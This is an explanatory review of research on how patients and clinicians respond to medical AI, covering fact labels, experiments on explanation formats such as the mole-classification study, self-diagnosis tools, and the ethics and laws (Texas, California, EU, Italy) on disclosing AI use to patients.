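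### What patients look for on a label

Patients could learn facts about a system from a label, a short standard summary like the one on packaged food. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed several ways to document AI systems but have seldom studied what patients think of them.

Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, asked 42 US patients what they would want to know about four heart-care tools, including a smartwatch and a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs. Writing in online focus groups in late 2022, the patients asked how accurate a tool was, what its limits were, who made it, who oversaw it, what it would cost them and whether anyone would sell their data. One wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests".

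Of the 42 patients, 33 thought AI software needed labels. Others feared that labels would confuse people or oversimplify, and one pointed out that many people do not understand nutrition labels. Some preferred to get the information from a consent form, a visit summary or a conversation with their doctor. Stroud and colleagues suggest that a label could give brief facts and direct people to more detailed material if they want it.

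Several of the same researchers then tested labels on 340 US patients (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 2026). The labels described an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots. Patients compared 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a device.

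| Difference between labels | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned or not | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High or low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Clinician oversight mentioned or not | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care mentioned or not | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data shared only if patients opt in, or unless they opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Expert endorsement mentioned or not | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External or internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
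| Proactive or reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Chance could explain both figures for safety checks. In this study, approval affected trust more than accuracy did, unlike in the rash experiment. But the two studies used different ranges of performance, so their rankings are not directly comparable.

Patients may still care about privacy and safety despite these figures. Both versions of the privacy statement gave patients some control over their data, and both versions of the safety statement promised some checking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this wording reassured people that basic protections existed, especially because the instructions said that their own clinician had recommended the device. A label stating that patients' data would be sold, or that there were no safety checks, could have had a much larger effect.

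The small effect of validation is more surprising. Internal validation tests a system on data like those used to build it, while external validation tests it on other patients or in other places. A system can do well on the first test and badly on the second. The focus-group patient who asked about "people like me" wanted the kind of evidence that external validation provides, but patients may not have realized this from the label's wording. In the rash experiment, the plainer statement that the training data represented the US population added 11.9 points.

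Comparing labels side by side makes differences easier to notice. In a second experiment, the same patients rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how a patient would come across a device in practice. Approval (odds ratio 1.73), high accuracy (1.59) and clinician oversight (1.47) still made them more willing to use the device. Added value, which had mattered in the paired comparisons, no longer had a clear effect on trust or willingness to use the device.

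These patients had volunteered for a research registry, and 78% of those who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical. Even among them, the labels affected some people more than others. High accuracy raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among people with high health literacy but by only 7.7 among those with lower health literacy. Clinician oversight added 30.1 points among people aged 55 or over, more than twice as much as among younger people. Patients who struggle most with health information could therefore respond to a label by relying on a clinician's word instead of the accuracy figures.

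### Is openness more important than accuracy?

In the 655-person study by Bansal and colleagues, trust rose with a doctor's openness about using AI but not with the AI's accuracy. This seems to contradict these results, but the study did not compare facts in the way the other experiments did. Bracic and colleagues gave every participant the facts about each visit, so they could not measure the value of a doctor's openness.

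The studies also seem to have handled accuracy differently. The 2025 paper's abstract refers to "perceived" accuracy. An earlier paper on the project, Bansal, Matta and Diaz-Ordonez (2024), *Understanding the Impact of AI Transparency in Healthcare Settings on Patient Satisfaction*, describes a plan to randomly vary how much the doctor relied on AI and how open the doctor was about it, but not accuracy. If the final study kept to that plan, its result for accuracy is a correlation between people's opinions. Bracic and colleagues varied performance at random, so their study is better evidence of how a performance figure affects trust.

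The odd result may also reflect a real effect. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people trusted less accurate AI more because they expected humans to oversee it more closely. In the rash experiment, each description stated whether a clinician was present, so participants did not have to guess, and better performance could only count in the AI's favour. A clinic that advertises a highly accurate system may therefore also need to tell patients what the doctor still does.

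Bansal himself warns against concluding that accuracy is unimportant. Semancik quotes him saying "one study is never enough" and notes that the study covered only primary care. Patients might weigh accuracy differently when a specialist uses AI to look for cancer.

### Do the persuasive facts show that a tool is safe for this patient?

The facts that persuade people are relevant to safety, but most provide little information about a particular patient. FDA approval shows that a system meets a basic standard, not that it works well in every hospital. A lack of approval can also mislead people, because some medical AI doesn't need FDA review and so hasn't failed it. A clinician's presence shows who is responsible, but doctors miss many of an AI's errors.

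A system can perform well on average but poorly for one group, even when its training data are representative. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a representative set of 10,000 photographs would include only about 200 from that group, which may be too few for the system to learn how a rash looks on their skin.

Local certification added less to people's trust than FDA or Mayo Clinic approval, even though Bracic and colleagues point out that a local review can show whether a system works where the patient is treated. This may be reasonable, since a small hospital may lack the staff and money to test AI properly. But a patient who discounts every local certificate will also discount those based on careful testing.

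The smartwatch results show how labels could mislead without containing anything false. Mentioning approval and oversight raised trust by a combined 34.8 points, assuming their effects add up, while high accuracy raised it by 16.6. People would then trust the less accurate device more if its label mentioned both and the more accurate device's label mentioned neither. Approval and oversight also made patients less inclined to seek a second opinion (odds ratios 0.63 and 0.75), which could harm them if the device was wrong.

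Zhu and colleagues recommend explaining technical facts by saying how they affect the patient's care, and warn that too much reassurance could create misplaced confidence. A label for the rash system could follow this advice by replacing "externally validated" with a result such as "in tests at three other hospitals, it was wrong for 1 in 20 patients with light skin and 1 in 5 with dark skin". This should make some patients more willing to rely on the system and others less.

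## Do explanations help patients tell when the system is wrong?

Patients can learn from an error rate how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about them. An explanation of their own result might help them judge this, if it gave them a way to spot a mistake. A good explanation should make people follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Suppose people who see only the result follow 70 of every 100 correct results and 40 of every 100 wrong ones. An explanation that raised the first number to 80 and lowered the second to 25 would do this. One that raised them to 80 and 60 would make the system more persuasive without helping people notice its mistakes.

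Researchers more often measure whether people like and trust an explanation than whether it helps them tell when the system is wrong. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, observe that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies with clinicians and found 33 that measured trust, of which 24 reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety, and two of those found that explanations made it worse.

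### Four ways to present a result

Suppose an app classifies a mole in a photograph as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It could give a bare prediction, which is the diagnosis with a confidence score. It could add a heat map, which colours the parts of the photograph that most influenced the result; similar cases, which are photographs of other people's moles that resemble this one; or written reasons, such as an uneven border or several colours.

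Each format has weaknesses. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that a common type of heat map can highlight a broad region instead of the exact structure that matters. Similar cases and written reasons can be one-sided, depending on how developers produce them.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared all four formats in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Their similar cases always had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so someone whose harmless mole was misclassified as melanoma would see pictures of melanomas. For the written reasons, the researchers gave their own model's diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a chatbot model that can interpret images, and asked it to justify that diagnosis from the photograph. Neither format was designed to present evidence against the diagnosis.

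### The mole experiment

The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. Columbia University's account of the published article gives the same two main effects, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

In spring 2024, 623 people without medical training learned how to recognise a melanoma. Each then judged photographs of six melanomas and six harmless moles. The AI was wrong about two of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four formats. They had some people judge each photograph before seeing the AI's answer and showed others the answer first.

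With AI, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. On melanomas it rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The AI therefore helped people avoid some false alarms but did not clearly help them recognise more cancers. The table gives the change in accuracy for each format, in percentage points.

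| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong was agreeing with it. With written reasons, people agreed with the AI's correct results 13.4 points more often than before, and with its wrong results 21.1 points more often.

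In this test, none of the explanation formats helped people tell when the AI was wrong. They mainly made people follow the AI more. The gap between how often people agreed with correct results and how often they agreed with wrong ones shrank by 6.0 points with a bare prediction, 5.8 with a heat map, 6.1 with similar cases and 7.7 with written reasons. Some of this is expected, because people already agreed with most of the correct results and had less room to agree more. But if explanations helped people spot errors, the gap should have shrunk less with them than with a bare prediction, and it hardly differed.

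The differences between formats are less certain than they look in the table. Chance could explain the difference between written reasons and a bare prediction, both when the AI was right (*p* = 0.18) and when it was wrong (*p* = 0.11). There is stronger evidence that the formats differed in how much accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. The gap in accuracy between the two situations was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 points with a bare prediction, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.03).

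People also failed to discount poor explanations. Three dermatologists had scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than examples of similar cases. Failing to discount the poor explanations did no harm in those cases because the AI was right. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

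The written reasons tended to cite features that were ambiguous or only partly present, and rarely described features that were absent. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, and many harmless moles are slightly asymmetrical, so the reason seemed sound. When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely with written reasons than with the other formats.

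Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they misjudged both of the mole photographs that the AI got wrong. Before seeing the AI's answers, these participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most easily misled. However, their definition exaggerates this link, because someone who is bad at judging moles will often get both photographs wrong even without seeing the AI's answers.

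People scored 75.8% with the AI's help, but would have scored 83.3% by copying all its answers. They relied on it too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong, as we would expect if they could not tell when it was wrong.

### When written reasons do more harm than good

Whether written reasons help on average depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, the average change in accuracy is:

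Written reasons: 13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*)

Bare prediction: 8.6*a* − 14.6(1 − *a*)

| AI's accuracy | Written reasons | Bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| 83.3% (as in the experiment) | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

Written reasons and a bare prediction do equally well when 4.8*a* = 6.5(1 − *a*), at an accuracy of about 58%. Below that, written reasons do worse than a bare prediction, but both do worse than no AI at all, since written reasons stop helping below about 61% and a bare prediction below about 63%. On these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to help lay people on average, it helps them more with written reasons.

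This calculation assumes that the effects stay the same as accuracy changes, but they may not. People who notice frequent mistakes might stop following the AI. A weaker AI might also make cruder mistakes, which would be harder to justify convincingly. The break-even point is also imprecise, because it is calculated from differences between formats that could partly be due to chance.

An average also treats all errors alike. If an AI with 83.3% accuracy assessed 1,000 moles, written reasons would lead to about 40 more correct judgements than a prediction alone where the AI was right and about 11 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 29. The harm would still outweigh the benefit if each of the 11 extra errors did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra correct judgement did good. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary appointment, although only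 some of the 11 errors would be missed melanomas.

The system's accuracy may also be below the break-even point for some patients even when its overall accuracy is above it. If a system that is right 83% of the time overall were right only 55% of the time on dark skin, giving patients with dark skin convincing reasons for a prediction would do them more harm than giving them the prediction alone.

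### Can doctors use explanations better?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph of skin. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and written reasons by about 18, though the difference between the formats could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, accuracy hardly changed, which the researchers attributed to the physicians' expertise.

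The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Physicians who are right about one time in nine can't become much less accurate. If a doctor replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, the doctor would have followed the AI's error, but accuracy would stay the same. The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence. They were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was. Experience probably helps, but this experiment does not overturn the evidence that doctors often miss an AI's mistakes.

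Explanations did help specialists in another experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

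| Advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Step-by-step reasons made radiologists follow good advice more often than a single diagnosis did, but had little effect on how often they followed bad advice. This result comes much closer to passing the test than any in the mole experiment. The lists of alternative diagnoses did badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else.

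The result has weak points. The 30% figure is based on only four wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 explained step by step. GPT-4's advice was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but not when they looked only at cases where all formats were right or all were wrong.

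Radiologists could compare each step with the scan and with what they had learned over an average of nearly 14 years. Participants in the mole experiment had only a short lesson, so they took a reason such as "the border is irregular" more as a hint about what to see than as a claim to check. Also, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis to the radiologists, while GPT-4V generated reasons supporting another model's diagnosis. Nobody has shown that step-by-step reasons would help patients as they helped these specialists.

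### Finding the name but not the next step

In the mole experiment, people had to choose between two answers, but someone with a rash usually has no idea what it might be. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a trial of a tool for this situation. Sayres and Liu work at Google, which developed the tool, and published the trial with colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*.

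The 2,345 participants imagined that a real patient's skin problem was their own. One group looked it up in their usual way, such as with a web search. Another used a prototype AI that showed three to seven possible conditions with textbook pictures. A third used the same display, but with conditions chosen by a panel of dermatologists, to imitate an AI that is always right.

The AI helped people name the condition correctly; 23% did so with it, compared with 8% using the usual methods. Even with the dermatologists' answers, which stood in for a perfect AI, only 36% named it correctly. People still had to pick one condition from several, and the display could not show them which picture matched.

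The tool also made people more willing to name a condition. In *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, Lutton (2026) reports figures of 41.2% for the search group and 62.3% for the AI group, which Sayres and Liu describe as the shares willing to do so. Subtracting those who were right leaves about 33% of the search group and 40% of the AI group who named the wrong condition. The AI therefore increased both correct and incorrect self-diagnoses, though it increased the correct ones more.

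Knowing the name of a condition is useful mainly if it leads to the right action. People chose a suitable next step, such as using a home remedy or booking an urgent appointment, about 60% of the time with their usual methods, and the AI did not significantly improve this. With the dermatologists' answers, the figure was 63%, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*. People with the AI were slightly more likely than the search group to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% against 27%). Sayres and Liu think the information may have been too general, since it described each condition but not the severity of the person's own case.

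*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that users of such an app tended to anchor on its example images, giving too much weight to what they saw first. This is a reason to doubt Xu and colleagues' suggestion that patients should see similar cases instead of written reasons. They argue that comparing pictures takes active thought, but in their own experiment, when the AI was wrong, similar cases misled people slightly more than a prediction alone did, though that difference could be due to chance.

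### Asking a chatbot to explain the doctor

Patients also use AI to make sense of what a doctor has told them. In China, Wuyao Ding and Junxiu Wang interviewed 48 people for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* and then, in January 2026, surveyed 546 adults who had recently used AI to interpret symptoms and had also seen a doctor or other health professional. Those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also trusted doctors more (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Trust was higher among people who said the AI had agreed with their doctor or helped them understand the doctor's reasoning.

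This does not show that using AI makes people trust their doctors. Everyone in the survey had used AI, so it could not compare them with people who had not. Someone who is trusting by nature may rate both the AI and the doctor highly, and the analysis did not adjust for age, education or health. The AI consultation and the medical visit could also have been about different illnesses.

Ding and Wang also report that people who thought well of the AI scored higher on "calibrated illness appraisal". The scores came from people's own answers about whether AI had helped them to judge their symptoms reasonably and stay calm. Nobody compared their judgements with a diagnosis. The mole experiment gives a reason not to rely on such answers, because people in it could feel confident in a wrong judgement.

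A chatbot asked to explain a doctor's diagnosis may justify it as one-sidedly as GPT-4V did. The patient would then understand the diagnosis better and trust the doctor more without learning whether the diagnosis or the trust was justified.

One interview shows how AI can instead help a patient question a doctor. The AI had suggested that the patient's radiating pain might be shingles. A doctor, seeing no rash, recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The patient trusted the first doctor less afterwards, although the examination may have been a sensible precaution.

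### What might work better

People could instead form their own view before they see the AI's. Patients prefer doctors to work this way, and Zewe reports that it might be more effective than giving people more detailed explanations. The mole experiment provides only weak evidence for this approach. Final accuracy was almost the same in either order. The share of lay people who deferred fully to the AI was about 8 points higher when the AI went first, but this could be due to chance. Among physicians with written reasons, it was 19 points higher. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which advice improved doctors' accuracy if it came before they had formed a view and did little if it came later. Judging first may also help patients less than it helps doctors, because a patient's first guess is a poor check on the AI.

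The system could also state its uncertainty. Xu told Columbia University that a good health AI should sometimes advise people not to rely heavily on its answer. A percentage alone is unlikely to be enough. In the mole experiment, the prediction without an explanation included the model's confidence, yet people still agreed with its wrong results 14.6 points more often than before. A confidence figure can help only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. If the software reports 90% for both its mistakes and its successes, the figure gives people another reason to believe the mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty, which would show what each part adds.

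A clinician could also explain the result, which many patients want. *Artificial intelligence in acne vulgaris patients* (Atak and Karadeniz, 2026) reports that 67.5% of 123 patients insisted on having a professional confirm an AI's advice. Sayres and Liu describe a study in which 110 people with skin problems used an app and then immediately saw a clinician. The clinicians considered the app helpful 92% of the time, partly because they and the patient could look at it together. This is encouraging for conversations between clinicians and patients, but it does not show whether patients became better at recognising the app's mistakes.

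Unlike a written explanation, a doctor can feel the mole, ask whether it has changed, and notice that a stated reason doesn't fit. This helps only if the doctor knows what the patient has read. Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed hid their use of AI because they feared seeming to distrust the doctor, while those who mentioned it generally received fuller explanations. The doctor must also have noticed the error, because a doctor who has accepted the AI's mistake may explain it more persuasively than any software.

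Learning where a system tends to fail might help patients more than reading why it gave a particular answer. In the mole experiment, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when a photograph contained atypical or unexpected features. An app could display a warning that it is less reliable when, for example, there is a scar beside the mole. Patients can check for a scar without having to judge whether a mole's border is irregular enough to suggest cancer.

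## Must clinicians tell patients, and how much?

Most ethicists hold that clinicians who use AI to help make a decision must tell the patient. Only some laws require this, and those usually require little more than a statement that AI is involved.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects the ethicists' view, which he calls the *disclosure thesis*. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025), he argues that telling patients may be wise, but that clinicians do no wrong by not telling them. His argument covers clinical decision support, where a person makes the final decision, but excludes software that keeps learning after a hospital installs it.

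### Informed consent

A doctor who asks for consent must disclose all *material* information, which is whatever a reasonable patient would find significant in deciding whether to accept the treatment. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites a survey in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. But it points out that doctors rarely mention other aids that affect treatment, such as software that reads electrocardiograms.

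Hatherley compares AI to the other influences on a doctor's judgment, drawing on Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these influences. Hatherley adds that what is material cannot be judged by patients' reactions. Gay doctors in a homophobic society would not be obliged to reveal their sexuality, even if many patients would refuse to see a gay doctor. He also argues that a reasonable patient would not share an irrational aversion to algorithms, and that nobody has shown that this aversion extends to the doctors who use them.

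Experiments going back to 2007 contradict that last claim, because people rated doctors lower for using a computer aid. The homophobia example still shows that such a reaction does not by itself create a duty to tell patients. But some reactions are reasonable, such as a dark-skinned patient's wariness of skin-cancer software trained mostly on pictures of white skin.

Courts have said little on the question. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that current US consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, consent law in the United States, Britain and Germany can deal with AI through existing ideas such as material risk and experimental use.

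Cohen thinks a legal duty to tell patients is likely strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe the AI's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) reply in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a patient's consent would not make it ethical to use such a tool.

### Refusing, contesting and honesty

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they cannot exercise unless they know it is being used. A patient might reasonably fear that a few companies will come to monopolise diagnosis, and not want to take part in that. Hatherley replies that this right is far too broad. Patients also have reasonable worries about how insurers manage care, but they cannot opt out of that. Once scanners have AI built in, a hospital would need a second set of machines for patients who object.

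*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* takes a middle position, arguing that patients have a weak claim to control how a doctor thinks but a stronger one when they object to something specific, such as their records going to an outside company.

Patients can also use the information without refusing anything. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that people who know AI contributed to their scan are better able to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. These uses do not require a second set of machines, so Hatherley's reply does not apply to them.

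Some ethicists say that not telling patients about AI can amount to deceit. Whether it does depends on what the patient would otherwise believe. If only software grades a retinal photograph, a patient who isn't told may wrongly believe that a doctor looked at it. A patient whose radiologist read the scan with some help from software has not been misled in the same way. Honesty therefore most clearly requires disclosure when software replaces a person, a case Hatherley's argument does not cover.

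### Error, bias and who is responsible

Supporters of disclosure also point out that a system can do worse in a new hospital than in testing, or worse for some ethnic groups, and that the clinician may not notice. Hatherley answers that a hospital should fix such a system, limit its role or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk instead shifts responsibility to them from the hospital, the developer and the regulator. Hospitals could then treat a notice as proof that they had done their duty.

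Spector-Bagdady and London share this worry. They describe "front-door consent", in which patients arriving for care sign long forms that they rarely read and cannot decline without going elsewhere. Adding a sentence about AI to such a form would give patients no real choice.

The objection is convincing for faults that a hospital could fix, but good systems also make errors. Surgeons tell patients about the risks that remain even when an operation is done well, and telling them does not excuse bad surgery. Similarly, a patient who is told that the software that cleared them misses 13 of every 100 cases could use that to decide whether to return if symptoms appear.

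Hatherley also sees a double standard, since doctors do not warn patients about their own biases. However, a hospital can test software on thousands of patients from each group, which it can rarely do for one doctor, so it has specific test results to disclose about the software.

A tool's design can also favour some values over others. Hatherley gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments likely to lengthen life above those likely to preserve its quality. But he argues that textbooks contain such preferences too, and that doctors can still discuss the options. A patient who would prefer a shorter, more comfortable life needs to hear that another treatment offers it, and being told that software ranked the treatments doesn't give them that information.

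Clinicians also have practical objections. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists mostly favoured telling patients, while doctors feared that doing so would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. These objections are a good reason not to announce every tool separately, but they don't justify withholding the use of one that may have determined the diagnosis.

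### Telling patients in proportion to the stakes

Mello, Char and Xu propose that hospitals ask how likely each tool is to cause physical harm, allowing for errors that staff would catch, and whether patients could do anything useful with knowing about the tool, such as opting out or checking a message more carefully. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* explains that a tool scoring high on both questions calls for consent, one scoring high on only one calls for notification, and one scoring low on both calls for neither.

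When a hospital does tell patients, Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, recommends that it cover six points:

- that it uses an AI tool
- what the tool does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's role
- why the hospital believes it improves care
- how the hospital monitors its performance, including in subgroups
- what choice the patient has, if any

*Consent All the Way Down* criticises this framework mainly because hospitals may leave patients uninformed on the assumption that staff catch errors, although Mello and colleagues admit that automation bias can stop them from doing so. It adds that few hospitals can judge the risk well. In a 2025 survey, only 8% of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify new AI risks. A hospital that cannot measure the risk may choose "neither" because that option requires no work.

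The experiments on how doctors check AI output support this criticism. A hospital could address it by measuring how many of a tool's errors the staff catch before deciding that patients need not be told about the tool.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, make disclosure the minimum for every tool. They interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine US hospital sites. In a questionnaire beforehand, participants agreed that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (4.48 out of 5) but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). The researchers then proposed three levels:

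| Level | What the patient gets | For which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A general written notice, for example on a website | Reliable, low-risk systems |
| Assent | A specific notice and the chance to say no | Intermediate risk, such as software that records and writes up visits |
| Consent | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives | Less reliable systems, or ones that act alone or that clinicians tend to follow uncritically |

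The interviews support the general idea better than the details. Of the 21 people who completed the questionnaire, 20 were white and 17 had a degree. Advisory council members are also unusually interested in how hospitals work. The researchers devised the levels themselves and have not yet tested them with other patients.

Their conclusion that doctors need not tell patients when they overrule the AI is doubtful. They reason that patients have left the final judgement to the doctor, but their participants wanted clear rules for handling such disagreements, and in the lung-scan experiment a disagreement changed what some people chose. Doctors need not report every trivial difference, but a patient deciding whether to wait six months has reason to know that the evidence conflicts.

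### Three cases

The table applies these positions to software that sharpens a scan, a tool that proposes a cancer diagnosis, and a score that runs unseen in a hospital's records and warns staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Except for Spector-Bagdady and London's view of the score, the entries are inferences from each position's principles.

| Position | Sharpens a scan | Proposes cancer | Hidden deterioration score |
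|---|---|---|---|
| Hatherley | No duty to tell | No duty to tell | No duty to tell |
| Spector-Bagdady and London | Prove it works; no consent needed | Prove it works; then consent if there is a real choice | Prove it works; no consent needed |
| Mello and colleagues | Neither notice nor consent | Notice or consent | Notice, or neither if staff catch errors |
| Stein and colleagues | General notice | Assent or consent | General notice if patients cannot refuse |

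The positions differ least in practice over the sharpening software. It could still do harm by smoothing a small tumour out of the image, but that is an error the hospital can check for and patients cannot. A line on the hospital's website would be enough for curious patients and would cost almost nothing.

Patients have the most reason to know about the use of AI when it proposes a cancer diagnosis, because they may have to decide whether to have a biopsy. Hatherley accepts that doctors must discuss the options and their risks. If the AI's result is the main evidence for the biopsy, it is hard to see how a doctor could discuss these honestly without mentioning that result.

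Mello uses the invented case of Mr Park to illustrate the hidden score. Software scans 60 facts in his record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if his risk of sepsis reaches 25%. His illnesses and recent surgery have made his baseline readings unusual, so the software sends no alert. The nurse notices the sepsis too late, and he dies. Telling him about the software on admission would probably not have saved him. The nurse needed to know that the software could miss patients like him, and that the absence of an alert did not mean he was safe.

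Patients usually cannot opt out of such a score. Jackson (2026) notes in *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* that hospitals cannot switch off some tools for one person. But a score may influence a decision that belongs to the patient. Stein and colleagues warn that staff could treat a high predicted risk of death as a sign that treatment is futile. If a prediction influenced a suggestion to stop treatment, the patient or family should know.

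### What the law requires

These are the main duties to tell patients in Texas, California and the European Union.

| Law | Who must tell | What and when | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188, from September 2025 | Licensed practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from records | That they use it; no set time or wording | None stated |
| Texas HB 149, from January 2026 | Providers, when AI is used in relation to care | That the patient is interacting with AI, by the first day of the service | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
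| California AB 3030, from January 2025 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI for clinical messages | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a person; in the message | Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), from August 2026 | Makers of systems that deal directly with people | That the person is interacting with AI | Where this is obvious |

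The disclosure requirement in Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* clearly covers a tool that suggests a patient has cancer. Whether it also covers software that sharpens images or a score that predicts a patient's deterioration depends on how broadly courts read "diagnostic purposes". Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* confirms that the law does not specify how doctors should make the disclosure. The state can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a deliberate one.

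HB 149 is harder to interpret. The text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, applies when a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", but the required statement is that the patient "is interacting with" AI. The medical association interprets the law as covering only patients who interact with AI, which would exclude all three cases above. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, says the law could affect virtually any AI used in care.

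HB 149 requires a clear, plain-language statement, though a provider may put it on a separate web page and link to it. Only the state can enforce the law, and a provider has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general may sue.

California's law is narrower and covers only generative AI that produces messages about a patient's clinical information. A radiologist who uses software to flag possible cancers is not sending such a message. The law exempts messages that a provider has reviewed (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025), and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026. The Medical Board of California (2026) states that the act governing medical practice does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI.

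The EU rule covers a chatbot that questions patients but not software that only the doctor sees. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is broader. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Article 7 requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, which seems to include all three cases.

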